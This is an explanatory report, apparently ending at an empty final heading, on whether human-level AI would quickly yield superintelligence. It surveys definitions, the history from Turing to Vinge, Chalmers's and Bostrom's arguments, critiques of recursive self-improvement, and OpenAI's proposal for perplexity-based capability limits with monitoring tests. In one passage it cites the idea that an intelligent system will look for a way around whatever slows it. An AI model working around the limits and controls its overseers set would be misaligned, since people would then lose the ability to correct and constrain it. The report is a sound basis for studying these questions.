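# From human-level AI to superintelligence: would faster research lead to a singularity?

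## What do "human-level AI", "superintelligence" and "singularity" mean?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems already do part of the work of AI research. They write code, run experiments and help to build their successors. A system as good as human researchers could in principle do all of it. Some people who study AI expect such a system to build a better one, which would build a better one still, until machines far surpassed humans within a few years or even months. Others expect hard problems, scarce computing power or the slow pace of the physical world to hold the process back. The vocabulary of this debate comes from philosophy, science fiction, economics and the AI companies, and people often use the same word to mean different things.

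### Human-level AI

Human-level AI, which most of the field calls artificial general intelligence (AGI), here means an AI system that can do about as well as a skilled human at nearly all cognitive work, including AI research. Other definitions differ mainly in which human they use for comparison. The philosopher Chalmers uses the average human in *The Singularity* (2010). *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses roughly median human performance across most cognitive tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues, in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), use a "well-educated adult" and test AI systems with the test batteries that psychologists give to people. These divide intelligence into broad abilities and many narrow ones, such as induction or spatial scanning. The AI systems of 2025 did well on the knowledge-heavy tests but very poorly at storing long-term memories.

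The choice of comparison matters because the median human cannot do AI research. A system at that level on most tasks might be worth a great deal to employers and still contribute nothing to the design of its successor. To assess the prospect of runaway progress, we therefore have to compare AI with people who are skilled at each job, and include AI research among the jobs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls research and development (R&D) automatable once AI can make improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers at an equal cost. It adds that companies might keep employing humans after that point because of slow adoption or regulation. Similarly, full automation of AI research means the point at which AI can do every task in AI research at least as well and as cheaply as people.

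Some critics think no definition of this kind can work. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human" is not a fixed standard, because people differ in schooling, culture and access to tools, and nobody has agreed on a list of tasks or on how much time or money people and machines may spend on them. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that human cognition was never general. It also faults a well-known definition by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind (a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task that humans can), for leaving out physical tasks such as walking. More evidence may not settle the dispute. In 2023 a research team claimed to see "sparks" of general intelligence in an early frontier model. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that supporters and critics of the claim largely agreed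 on what the model did but disagreed on whether that counted as general intelligence.

These are serious objections to treating AGI as a scientific property. They apply much less to the narrower comparison, since an AI company can test whether a system does the work of its research staff by giving it that work.

The term "human-level" is hard to apply because a system's abilities do not all improve at the same rate. AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Yet GPT-6, which OpenAI released in September 2026, fails some of the company's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. A system will probably surpass people at its strongest skills long before it matches them at its weakest, so "human-level" is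 better thought of as a period than as a single date.

### Superintelligence

A superintelligence is an AI system that far outperforms the best humans, and organisations of humans, at nearly all cognitive work. Not all definitions mention organisations. Nick Bostrom's 2014 definition, which the expert survey *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) quotes, requires only that an intellect greatly exceed human cognitive performance in virtually all domains. Chalmers suggests that a superintelligence should be at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. *From AGI to ASI* uses a deliberately demanding definition, under which the system must outperform large collectives of human experts on virtually everything.

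If we read Bostrom's test as a comparison with individuals, a system could pass it and still fail the stricter test. It might out-think any single physicist but know less, and get less done, than the whole physics profession. Organisations do most AI research today, so the stricter test is more useful for judging how much faster research would go.

There is no agreed way to measure "far", whichever comparison is used. Chalmers grants that his argument assumes intelligence is a single quantity that can be compared across systems, and that a reader may reject this assumption. He also stipulates that intelligence should be judged wholly by behaviour. Whether a superintelligence would be conscious is a separate question, and the effect it could have on the pace of research would be the same either way.

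### From Turing to Vinge

The idea is nearly as old as the electronic computer. Alan Turing presented a version of it in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme made in Manchester. He suggested that thinking machines would soon surpass human abilities.

In a short piece for the collection *The Scientist Speculates*, the statistician I. J. Good (1962) argued that anyone who could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard could probably build one with that of a baby at many times the expense, and a baby Newton for a little more. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) gave the argument the form that lasted. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far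 surpasses every intellectual activity of any human. Since designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Whether it would is disputed. He called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it is docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Many later quotations omit that condition. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century.

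Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, later introduced the word "singularity" in a 1983 opinion article and made it famous with an essay for a NASA-sponsored symposium. In that essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He used the word to mean the point at which existing models of the world stop working and something unforeseeable takes over. The mathematician John von Neumann had used it earlier, in a conversation that his colleague Stanislaw Ulam wrote down. Vinge thought von Neumann was referring to ordinary technical progress, while he himself considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity.

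By the time Chalmers surveyed the subject, "singularity" had at least three senses. In the loose sense, technology changes so fast that nobody can predict the consequences. In the strict sense, borrowed from mathematics, speed and intelligence go to infinity at a finite date. Chalmers preferred a middle sense, Good's intelligence explosion, whether or not it reaches infinity. The strict sense is the useful one for precise argument, because "intelligence explosion" already covers the middle one. Below, "singularity" means growth that would reach infinity at a finite date in a mathematical model, except where the loose sense is specified.

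### Where AI progress comes from

Good wrote of a machine that designs better machines, but developers train today's leading AI systems rather than designing them directly. In training, a program adjusts a very large set of numbers, the model's weights, until the model's outputs fit the examples and feedback it receives. This takes a lot of computing power, or compute, and a single run can take three months or more. More training compute has been one steady source of better models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total supply of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year.

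A second source is better algorithms, the methods developers use to build and train the model. Algorithmic efficiency describes how little compute is needed to reach a given level of performance. On one simple measure that Cunningham and colleagues use, the compute required to match GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Researchers usually have to test ideas on computers to find such improvements, so experiments need compute too. By one estimate, only 10 per cent of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went into the final training runs of its models, and the rest went into experiments and other training that did not directly shape a public product.

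Data is what models learn from. For years it was mostly text from the internet and demonstrations by human experts. In mathematics and coding, where a computer can check an answer, models now also learn from whether their own attempts succeed.

The remaining ingredient is inference, which means running a model after training. An AI system uses inference compute both when it answers customers and when it does research, so a company with human-level AI could, in effect, turn inference compute into researchers.

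Software can improve faster than hardware. A better training method can be used almost immediately, and the improved system can then help with the research, whereas better hardware typically requires years of manufacturing and construction. Chan and colleagues therefore concentrate on software. A *software intelligence explosion* would come from better algorithms, data and code alone, with the stock of chips roughly fixed.

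One common measure, the task time horizon, rates an AI system by the length of the tasks it can complete, based on how long they take a skilled person. A system with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take such a person two hours, however long the system itself takes. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, keeps the best-known series of these measurements. Chan and colleagues report that the horizon doubled roughly every seven months at first, and has doubled about every three months since 2024.

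### Four claims under one name

With the inputs in view, it is possible to pull apart four claims that arguments about an intelligence explosion often run together.

1. *AI speeds up AI research.* Research advances faster with AI than it would with human researchers alone, and the ratio between the two is the research speed-up. This is a modest claim. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives examples that go back to 2016, when researchers used AI to find better optimisation algorithms for training neural networks.
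2. *The speed-up sustains itself.* AI progress keeps getting faster with no growth in the number of human researchers or in computing power. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration.
3. *Years of progress fit into months.* AI systems improve in months or less by as much as they would otherwise have improved in years.
4. *Capability goes to infinity in finite time.* This is the singularity in the strict sense. If each doubling of speed took half as long as the one before, and the first took two years, infinitely many doublings would fit into four years.

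The modest claim can be true while the others are false. Better computer chips already help engineers design better chips, and most technologies contribute to their own improvement in some way, but this has seldom led to runaway improvement. A laboratory might use AI to double its pace of research and then stay at that pace, or slow down again as good ideas became harder to find.

Self-sustaining acceleration does not have to be dramatic, either. If the pace of AI progress rose by 10 per cent every year with people and chips held constant, the acceleration would be self-sustaining, but it would take about 26 years before a month brought as much progress as a year does now. The acceleration might also stop. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts in which AI rapidly improves the parts of model-building that suit it, until the parts it cannot improve limit the pace.

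Infinity is a separate kind of claim, and Ord, who works with the equations that produce it, is not sure anyone in the field believes it will literally happen. Some limit would intervene, and such a model's usefulness depends on how well it describes the years before that limit.

In September 2026, two groups of researchers used "intelligence explosion" for different items on this list. Chan and colleagues mean years of AI progress happening in months, while Cunningham and colleagues mean capabilities going to infinity in finite time. If AI progress ran ten times faster for two years and then levelled off, that would count as an intelligence explosion only under the first definition. From here on, this report uses the phrase as Chan and colleagues do.

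"Recursive self-improvement", another popular name for the process, has an even looser meaning. Ord applies it even where humans do almost all of the work, while two writers at the AI company Anthropic reserve it for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement. A claim that recursive self-improvement "has begun" is therefore ambiguous unless the writer specifies which meaning they intend.

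All four claims are about AI systems, and none covers what happens outside the laboratory. Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI could improve faster at the narrow skills needed to improve algorithms than at the broader work that the economy pays for. Chan and colleagues think that even systems that surpassed people at everything might not speed up technology much if experiments, supply chains and regulation were still slow. Whether human-level AI leads quickly to superintelligence is therefore a separate question from how fast the wider world would then change, and evidence about one is mostly not evidence about the other.

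## What separates a human-level system from a superintelligent one?

An AI system that matches a skilled researcher could fall short of superintelligence because it works too slowly, because too few copies of it are running, or because some ideas are beyond it however long it works. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom described a form of superintelligence for each of these gaps:

- *Speed superintelligence* can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster.
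- *Collective superintelligence* consists of many lesser minds whose combined performance, across many general fields, far exceeds that of any existing system.
- *Quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter.

Bostrom imagined a mind running ten thousand times faster than a human one, which could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. The thesis would be no better than one the same mind wrote over several years at normal speed. He illustrated differences in the quality of intelligence with the gap between humans and animals such as chimpanzees. Neither a thousand chimpanzees nor one chimpanzee running a thousand times faster would write the thesis.

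### Copying a human-level system

Suppose a company has trained a system that does AI research about as well as a skilled human. The system is a file of weights, so the company can run as many copies as its chips allow. Even at human speed, a copy running all 168 hours of the week would work about as many hours as four people with 40-hour weeks. It would probably think faster than a person too. *From AGI to ASI* notes that language models can already take in several books in seconds, and that developers can use extra compute either to finish one line of thought sooner or to pursue many at once.

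Copies can also share what they learn in a way that people cannot. A researcher has to teach what they have learned to each colleague, who may need months to absorb it. With identical copies, developers can calculate how each copy's experience should change its weights, average those changes and apply the average to every copy. *From AGI to ASI* describes one possible end point, a "super-collective" of very many similar copies that continuously pool their knowledge and cooperate closely. The paper compares it to the Borg in *Star Trek*.

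Some people conclude that a company with human-level AI and enough chips would immediately have what Bostrom calls a collective superintelligence. Each copy would only match human researchers, but a hundred thousand copies working round the clock might get more done than any AI company does today.

The first human-level system could need so many chips that the company that built it could run only a few copies. The copies might also share what they learn less well than the argument assumes. A copy with poor long-term memory, like that of AI systems in 2025, might have only its written notes on yesterday's experiment to pass on. Both problems could be temporary. If a hundred thousand competent researchers cannot do what one brilliant researcher can, the company would also have a shortage of talent, and it is less clear that time would fix that.

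### Can many ordinary minds replace one exceptional mind?

The standard economic model of research adds every researcher's effort into a single total. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that this implies enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and his own model includes tasks that a weaker AI system cannot do however many copies are running.

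The students would do well on some tasks. Suppose each student has a 1-in-10,000 chance of solving a problem. If *N* students try independently, each with chance *p*, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, which is more than 99 per cent for 50,000 students.

But *p* may be zero for an idea that takes years of background to see, and then no number of students is enough. The formula also assumes that the students fail for different reasons. Copies of one AI system have all learned from the same data, so they are likely to overlook the same things, and the fifty-thousandth copy may add almost nothing. Somebody then has to pick out the few right answers from nearly 50,000 wrong ones, which is easy if a computer can check them, as it often can in mathematics and coding.

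When nobody can check the answer, the group might vote. If 101 people each have a 60 per cent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. If each has only a 40 per cent chance, the majority will be right about 2 per cent of the time. So adding students makes the majority less likely to be right on questions that most first-year students get wrong.

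A 1999 chess game came close to a direct test. Garry Kasparov, then the world's top-rated player, played over the internet against "the World", a team of more than 50,000 people who voted on each move. Kasparov won, but he needed four months and 62 moves, and the World played far better than its average member could have. Much of its strength came from a few young experts who published analysis for the voters. It's hard to say how much the other voters contributed.

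Running many copies of an AI system speeds up some parts of AI research more than others. A company can divide bug reports, or fifty variations on a training run, among fifty copies and get the results back in a fraction of the time. Fifty copies help much less with choosing the one research direction that should get most of the company's compute for the next year, because that choice depends on weighing many considerations together, and the company may not learn whether it chose well until the year is over. Extra copies also don't help much with tasks in which each step depends on the one before, such as a long proof, although a faster copy does.

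The strength of Tadepalli's example as an objection to the "superhuman from its first day" argument depends on which human the AI system matches. If it matches a merely competent researcher, the company gets almost unlimited competent staff but still has to rely on its few exceptional humans for direction. That would help enormously, but it wouldn't be enough to outperform organisations at nearly all cognitive work. If the system matches Radford, the objection is much weaker. The company could run a thousand copies of a system as good as he is, which is far more researchers of that quality than it could hire, and no existing research group is comparable.

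### Intelligence as a group achievement

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas argue in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (*Science*, 2026) that the next leap in intelligence will be social and plural, rather than the creation of one enormous mind. They see it in teams of people and AI systems, in AI agents that copy themselves and collaborate, and even inside single models. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and the paper describes these steps as a "society of thought" engaged in debate. The researchers say that the intelligence explosion "is already here" and that the open question is whether people will build social institutions to match it.

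That is a looser use of "intelligence explosion" than this report's, and the article is more useful on what makes a group intelligent. It cites a 2010 study by Woolley and colleagues, which found that groups that did well on one kind of task tended to do well on others, and that the members' individual intelligence predicted group performance only weakly. If so, good organisation could make up for a lack of brilliant members. But when Bates and Gupta ran similar experiments in 2017, individual IQ accounted for around 80 per cent of the differences between groups. The evidence from small human groups is too mixed to settle whether organisation can replace talent.

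The plural view also casts doubt on the Borg-like collective. If groups do well because their members see a problem differently, a company that runs a million copies of one model gets a lot of labour but little variety. Training several different models would add variety, but they would share what they learn less easily than identical copies do.

### Uneven ability

The argument so far has assumed a system that matches people equally well in every area, but such a system may never exist. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI had tried its models on unsolved mathematics problems for more than a year before an upgraded one made a breakthrough. Solutions to old problems then appeared in quick succession in one Slack conversation. Yet GPT-6 still fails some of the company's research debugging tasks.

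If this pattern lasts, the first system to meet the definition of human-level AI will already have something like quality superintelligence in mathematics, and perhaps in other fields. This strengthens the "first day" argument in one respect, because the copies would be much more capable than ordinary researchers, but it also means there may be no distinct first day.

Strong skills can make up for weak ones in some kinds of work but not in others. A system that is brilliant at mathematics but bad at choosing experiments might find a better training algorithm by a route no human would take, but it could also waste months of compute on the wrong experiment.

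### Measuring the distance above human level

Several research groups have proposed scales for rating AI systems. In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind rank systems by the share of skilled adults they outperform. A "competent" system reaches the 50th percentile, an "expert" one the 90th and a "virtuoso" the 99th, while a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. They rate narrow and general systems separately, so a chess program can be superhuman at chess without being close to AGI. The scale works well up to human level, but because percentiles stop at 100, a system slightly better than the best human gets the same rating as one that is vastly better.

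*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) sets a higher bar for its top level, superintelligence. A system must beat groups of human experts in every family of tasks tested. For each family, testers divide the system's average lead over the experts by the standard error of that lead, and the ratio must reach a threshold such as 2. The ratio measures how confident we can be that the system is ahead, not how far ahead it is. Suppose the average lead is 1 point, with a standard deviation of 10 points across tasks. The ratio would be 0.5 with 25 tasks, so the system would fail, but the same lead over 400 tasks would give a ratio of 2, and it would pass. The top level also requires sustained, accelerating self-improvement, so it is poorly suited to asking whether superintelligence would cause such acceleration.

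Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure in 2007 that does without humans altogether. Their "universal intelligence" scores an agent π by how well it does in every environment that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ)

Here *V* is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1, and *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment. The sum runs over all environments. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so an agent scores well mainly by doing well in many simple environments.

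The formula gives one precise definition of general intelligence, but nobody can use it to test a real system, because no program can calculate *K* in general. It also gives an environment 2^100 times less weight than another if its shortest program is 100 bits longer, so a huge improvement at something as complicated as AI research might barely change the score. A system with twice the score would not necessarily do research twice as fast.

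Another definition of superintelligence, which gentic.news attributes to an OpenAI policy document, is AI that can outperform the smartest humans even when those humans have AI assistance. Better AI tools make this standard harder to meet because they also make the humans more capable. A system meets it only when people can no longer add enough to their tools to keep up with it.

### OpenAI's proposal and perplexity

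In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, call for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". They argue that even a perfectly aligned AI system, one that has the goals its makers intended, could be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and as people become more capable. Developers would also have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The test for the first threshold would focus on whether people can monitor the AI system.

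The proposal contains no number for how much smarter than people AI may become. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* quotes a post in which Altman wrote that society would soon have to decide this. OpenAI favours basing the thresholds on perplexity, which it describes as "our closest approximation of model IQ", alongside other tests.

Eight days earlier, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had made the technical case in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict a very large body of data. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each token that might come next. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln(*p*) over text the model has not seen, where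 *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Lower scores are better, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would score 0.

The table gives OpenAI's figures as Free Press Journal reports them. The middle column converts each score, assuming it uses natural logarithms, into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gave to the correct token.

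| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What OpenAI reports at that level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Above 45% | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50–51% | Not yet known; Pachocki expects new abilities |

The gains look small next to the abilities that came with them, and nobody knew in advance which ability would appear at which score. Pachocki concedes this, so a limit at 0.70 would cap a score whose effects nobody can yet describe. He still prefers perplexity to tests of particular skills, which can detect only the abilities somebody thought to test for. His reason, quoted in Mint's *Explained*, is that surprising new abilities emerge mainly from progress in prediction.

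Perplexity doesn't capture any of the gains made after pretraining. Step-by-step reasoning, for example, makes a model far more capable without changing its perplexity. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's scores barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models improved enormously. The omission is serious by Pachocki's own account. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) recalls that early results on reasoning models in 2023 convinced him he would live to see machines "meaningfully smarter than ourselves", yet the measure he now proposes would not have detected that advance.

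Scores from different companies are also hard to compare. If a model splits text into fewer, longer tokens, each token is harder to predict, so its score per token is worse even if it predicts the whole text equally well. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* corrects for this by dividing each model's total prediction error over the text by the same number of tokens. Corrections like this don't help when companies test on different texts, and OpenAI's main test set comes from its own internal code. Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord suspects the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

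*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that, even on the same text, a model can become more accurate and still get a worse perplexity score than a less accurate one if its confidence has risen by more than its accuracy justifies. The lowest possible score is also unknown, because some of any text is unpredictable. Pachocki expects that as models approach this minimum, smaller improvements in perplexity will bring larger gains in intelligence, which would make evenly spaced limits misleading.

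The biggest difficulty with using perplexity to set a limit "relative to people" is that it has no useful human reference point. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-Token Prediction* (2022) found that people were worse at predicting ordinary web text than even a small version of GPT-3. By that standard, AI passed human level years before it could do a researcher's job. Perplexity may help rank OpenAI's models against each other, but it doesn't measure how far any of them is ahead of a person.

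## Does it follow that human-level AI would build something far smarter?

Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow from the first ultraintelligent machine, because it could design better machines. Strictly, his reasoning shows only that it could design better machines than people can, not that it could design one better than itself. Chalmers fills this gap by pointing out that people built the first machine, so it can't be better than the best machine people are able to build. If it can design a machine better than that, it can design one better than itself, and its successor can do the same.

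The argument still has two gaps. Good started with a machine far beyond human ability, whereas a human-level system only equals its makers. And if each new machine improves on the last by a smaller amount, the series may not get very far.

### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers rebuilt the argument so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which step they reject:

1. *Equivalence.* There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
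2. *Extension.* Soon after that, there will be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
3. *Amplification.* Soon after that, there will be superintelligence.

Each premise assumes that nothing stops people or AI systems from using their ability to build more intelligent systems. A war or a shortage of resources could stop them, but Chalmers thinks the most likely obstacle is that people or the AI systems won't want to build them.

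The question assumes the equivalence premise, so we can grant it. Chalmers defends the extension premise by asking how people would have made the human-level system. Some methods stop at human level. A more accurate emulation of a brain, for example, is no smarter than the brain. But developers make today's AI with machine learning, and they can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer, so the extension premise looks fairly safe. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, written when GPT-4 was a leading model, raises the worry that text written by people may not teach a model to surpass them. Developers have since partly solved this in mathematics and coding, where models can learn from checked answers.

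That leaves amplification, which depends on what Chalmers calls the *proportionality thesis*. This thesis holds that a given increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If one designer is 10 per cent more intelligent than another, then the best system it can design is also at least 10 per cent more intelligent than the best the other can design.

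Suppose the thesis is true and each generation of AI is 10 per cent more intelligent than the one before. After 49 generations, AI is more than 100 times as intelligent as at the start. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5, then 2.5, and so on, every system still builds a better one, but the total gain never reaches 22 per cent. Good's inference holds in both cases, so we can't use it to determine which one we are in.

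Even the first case need not be fast. Forty-nine generations take about four years if each lasts a month, and about half a century if each lasts a year. Chalmers expects speed because he separately assumes that the AI systems will run on much faster hardware than brains, and by "soon after" he means within decades. Someone could accept his whole argument and still not expect years of AI progress to happen in months.

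### How good is the evidence for proportionality?

Chalmers's main evidence is a comparison between Turing and an average person. He suggests that their design abilities differed relatively little, yet Turing gave us the computer and the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that this is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made, so it can't show that the returns would last through many rounds of self-improvement. He also doubts that the example is about intelligence, because many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent but designed nothing comparable.

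Both objections seem right insofar as the Turing example is weak evidence, and Chalmers doesn't claim that his argument is conclusive. In a 2012 reply to 26 commentaries on his paper, he wrote that his case may depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and that he was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on it.

He also passed on a parody from a teacher in one of his audiences, in which a superteacher surpasses every existing teacher at all kinds of teaching. Since training teachers is a kind of teaching, the superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. The reasoning has the same form as Good's, but nobody expects a teaching explosion. A teacher who is 10 per cent better doesn't necessarily produce pupils who teach 10 per cent better, partly because no teacher can enlarge a pupil's brain. AI differs in that developers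 can enlarge a model, but this doesn't show that the gains would stay proportionate.

Whether the thesis is true also depends on how we measure intelligence. Chalmers notes that if it holds on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. He therefore gives a second version of the argument that doesn't rely on the concept of intelligence. It needs one ability that AI can use to build AI with more of that ability, such as programming, and another that people care about and that rises with the first, such as scientific reasoning. This version is more precise, and it makes another possible flaw easier to see. AI might become much better at programming but hardly any better at science.

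### How strong is the feedback?

Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) illustrates the problem by comparing it to the first artificial nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. A neutron can split a uranium atom and release more neutrons, which can split further atoms. The average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to is called *k*. The reaction levels off if *k* is below 1, but if *k* is above 1, it keeps growing until someone stops it.

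In Fermi's pile *k* reached 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. This growth was slow enough to manage because 0.6 per cent of the neutrons arrived late, from the decay of fission products. If *k* had been 1.0006 counting only the immediate neutrons, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of a feedback loop depends on how much each round adds and how long each round takes.

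For AI, the equivalent of *k* is the return on *cognitive reinvestment*, or how much more ability an AI system gains by using its existing ability to improve itself. Yudkowsky describes an "intelligence fizzle" if the return is well below 1, a "combustion" like ordinary economic growth if it is slightly above, and an explosion if it is far above and each round is short. He expects the explosion. People have never used the gains from farming, science and computing to give themselves larger brains or faster neurons, but an AI system could use its gains to improve its own software without waiting for a new chip factory. He also thinks human minds are far from the best possible design, since most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads.

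This is a good argument that there is room for improvement above human level, but it is much less useful for estimating how much work the improvements would take.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gives that work a name. *Recalcitrance* is the amount of effort it takes to raise an AI system's intelligence by one unit, and *optimisation power* is the effort that people and machines put in, weighted by its quality. As Thorstad sets it out:

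Rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

If an AI system's research effort is proportional to its intelligence, and recalcitrance stays the same, intelligence grows exponentially. That could be quite slow. At 2 per cent a year, it would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. Bostrom gets something far more dramatic by assuming that recalcitrance *falls* in inverse proportion to intelligence, so that each improvement makes the next one easier. In his worked example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and goes to infinity at 18. (The numbers come out if human effort stays constant and the AI system, which matches it at the start, adds its own.)

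He infers that recalcitrance will fall from Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. If roughly constant effort has kept doubling the capability of AI systems, then each doubling has added more capability than the last for about the same effort, so each unit of improvement must have become easier.

### Ideas get harder to find

Moore's law took more and more research effort to sustain. Thorstad cites a 2020 study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which found that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. The doublings continued because the industry increased its research effort about eighteen-fold.

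Other fields show the same pattern. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back, so that the easy ones are caught first. He doesn't expect AI systems that do research to avoid this, because the difficulty comes from the problems themselves.

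The best reply is in a reader's comment on *Summary*, an online digest of Thorstad's paper. Progress can accelerate even though each doubling is harder than the last, if AI's research output grows faster than the difficulty does.

The semiconductor figures show how that could happen. At one doubling every two years, transistor counts doubled between 21 and 22 times over those 43 years. If the effort needed rose eighteen-fold, each doubling took only about 14 per cent more research than the one before. If each doubling had also raised the industry's research output by 20 per cent, with no new staff, the doublings would have come faster and faster. With an increase of 10 per cent, they would have slowed down. The eighteen-fold rise in effort therefore counts against Bostrom's reading of Moore's law, but it doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion.

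Another of Thorstad's objections suggests that the increase would be small. Transistors per chip rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing power brought roughly linear gains in performance.

This is a serious problem for anyone who expects intelligence to keep pace with hardware, but it depends heavily on the scale used to measure intelligence. Chess players measure strength in Elo points, and every 400 points of advantage multiplies the stronger player's expected odds by ten. A linear gain in Elo is therefore an exponential gain in the odds of winning. Neither scale measures how much more research a better system gets done, which is what we need to know. The same commenter suggests setting intelligence aside and asking how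 cheaply AI can do the equivalent of a year of a researcher's work.

### Bottlenecks and bursts of growth

If AI makes nine-tenths of a research project instantaneous but can't speed up the remaining tenth, the whole project gets only ten times faster. Thorstad expects such bottlenecks because better AI needs energy, minerals and factories as well as ideas, and nobody can supply all of these thousands of times faster overnight.

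A tenfold speed-up would still squeeze ten years of research into one. An AI system could also work on removing the bottleneck. Yudkowsky points out that uranium bricks don't try to push out the control rod that slows their reaction, whereas an intelligent system will look for a way around whatever is slowing it down. That's a good answer if the obstacle is inefficient code, but a weaker one if it is a shortage of chips. Researchers have to measure how much the supply of chips limits AI research.

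Thorstad also thinks a claim of such extreme growth needs far more evidence than anyone has offered. Many things grow at an accelerating rate for a while and then stop. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. Under a well-known model from 1960, it would have reached infinity in 2026, but growth slowed.

The commenter on *Summary* replies that the world economy has tended to accelerate over the very long run, so another acceleration would hardly be extraordinary. That record does make the idea less outlandish, but it covers economies, not the intelligence of machines. A simpler reply is that an AI boom only has to last until AI is superintelligent. Nobody has a good measure of how far AI is from that point, so we can't say how long the boom would need to last.

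### Can a mind outgrow its surroundings?

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, raised a different objection in his 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He argued that intelligence depends not just on a brain but also on a body, a culture and an environment full of problems to solve. A human brain in the body of an octopus would probably not survive for long on the sea floor. On this view, a machine with a better "brain" and the same surroundings would soon stop getting more capable.

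Chalmers had already answered similar objections from other critics. He argued that if bodies and cultures are essential to intelligence, developers can give an AI system a robotic body and put it among other intelligent systems. This reply works particularly well for AI research, because the system can deal directly with the code, computer experiments and colleagues that largely make up its surroundings. It works less well for medicine or engineering, where the system would have to wait for patients to recover or for someone to build a prototype.

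Chollet also argued that we are already surrounded by self-improving systems and that friction has kept them from exploding. Science produces better instruments and more scientists, who do more science. Yet in his view it has advanced at a roughly steady pace despite exponentially growing effort. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* gives a commercial example. A company spends $5 million on a new process that saves it $300,000 a year. The savings can fund more research, so the feedback is positive, but the company needs more than sixteen years to recover its investment.

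Yudkowsky answers that the human brain stayed the same throughout the history of science and business. If each generation of microscopes had also made biologists twice as clever, biology might have gone very differently. This is a fair point, and it makes the history less useful to both sides, because a loop in which the researchers never get smarter provides little evidence about one in which they do.

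### One project or the whole economy?

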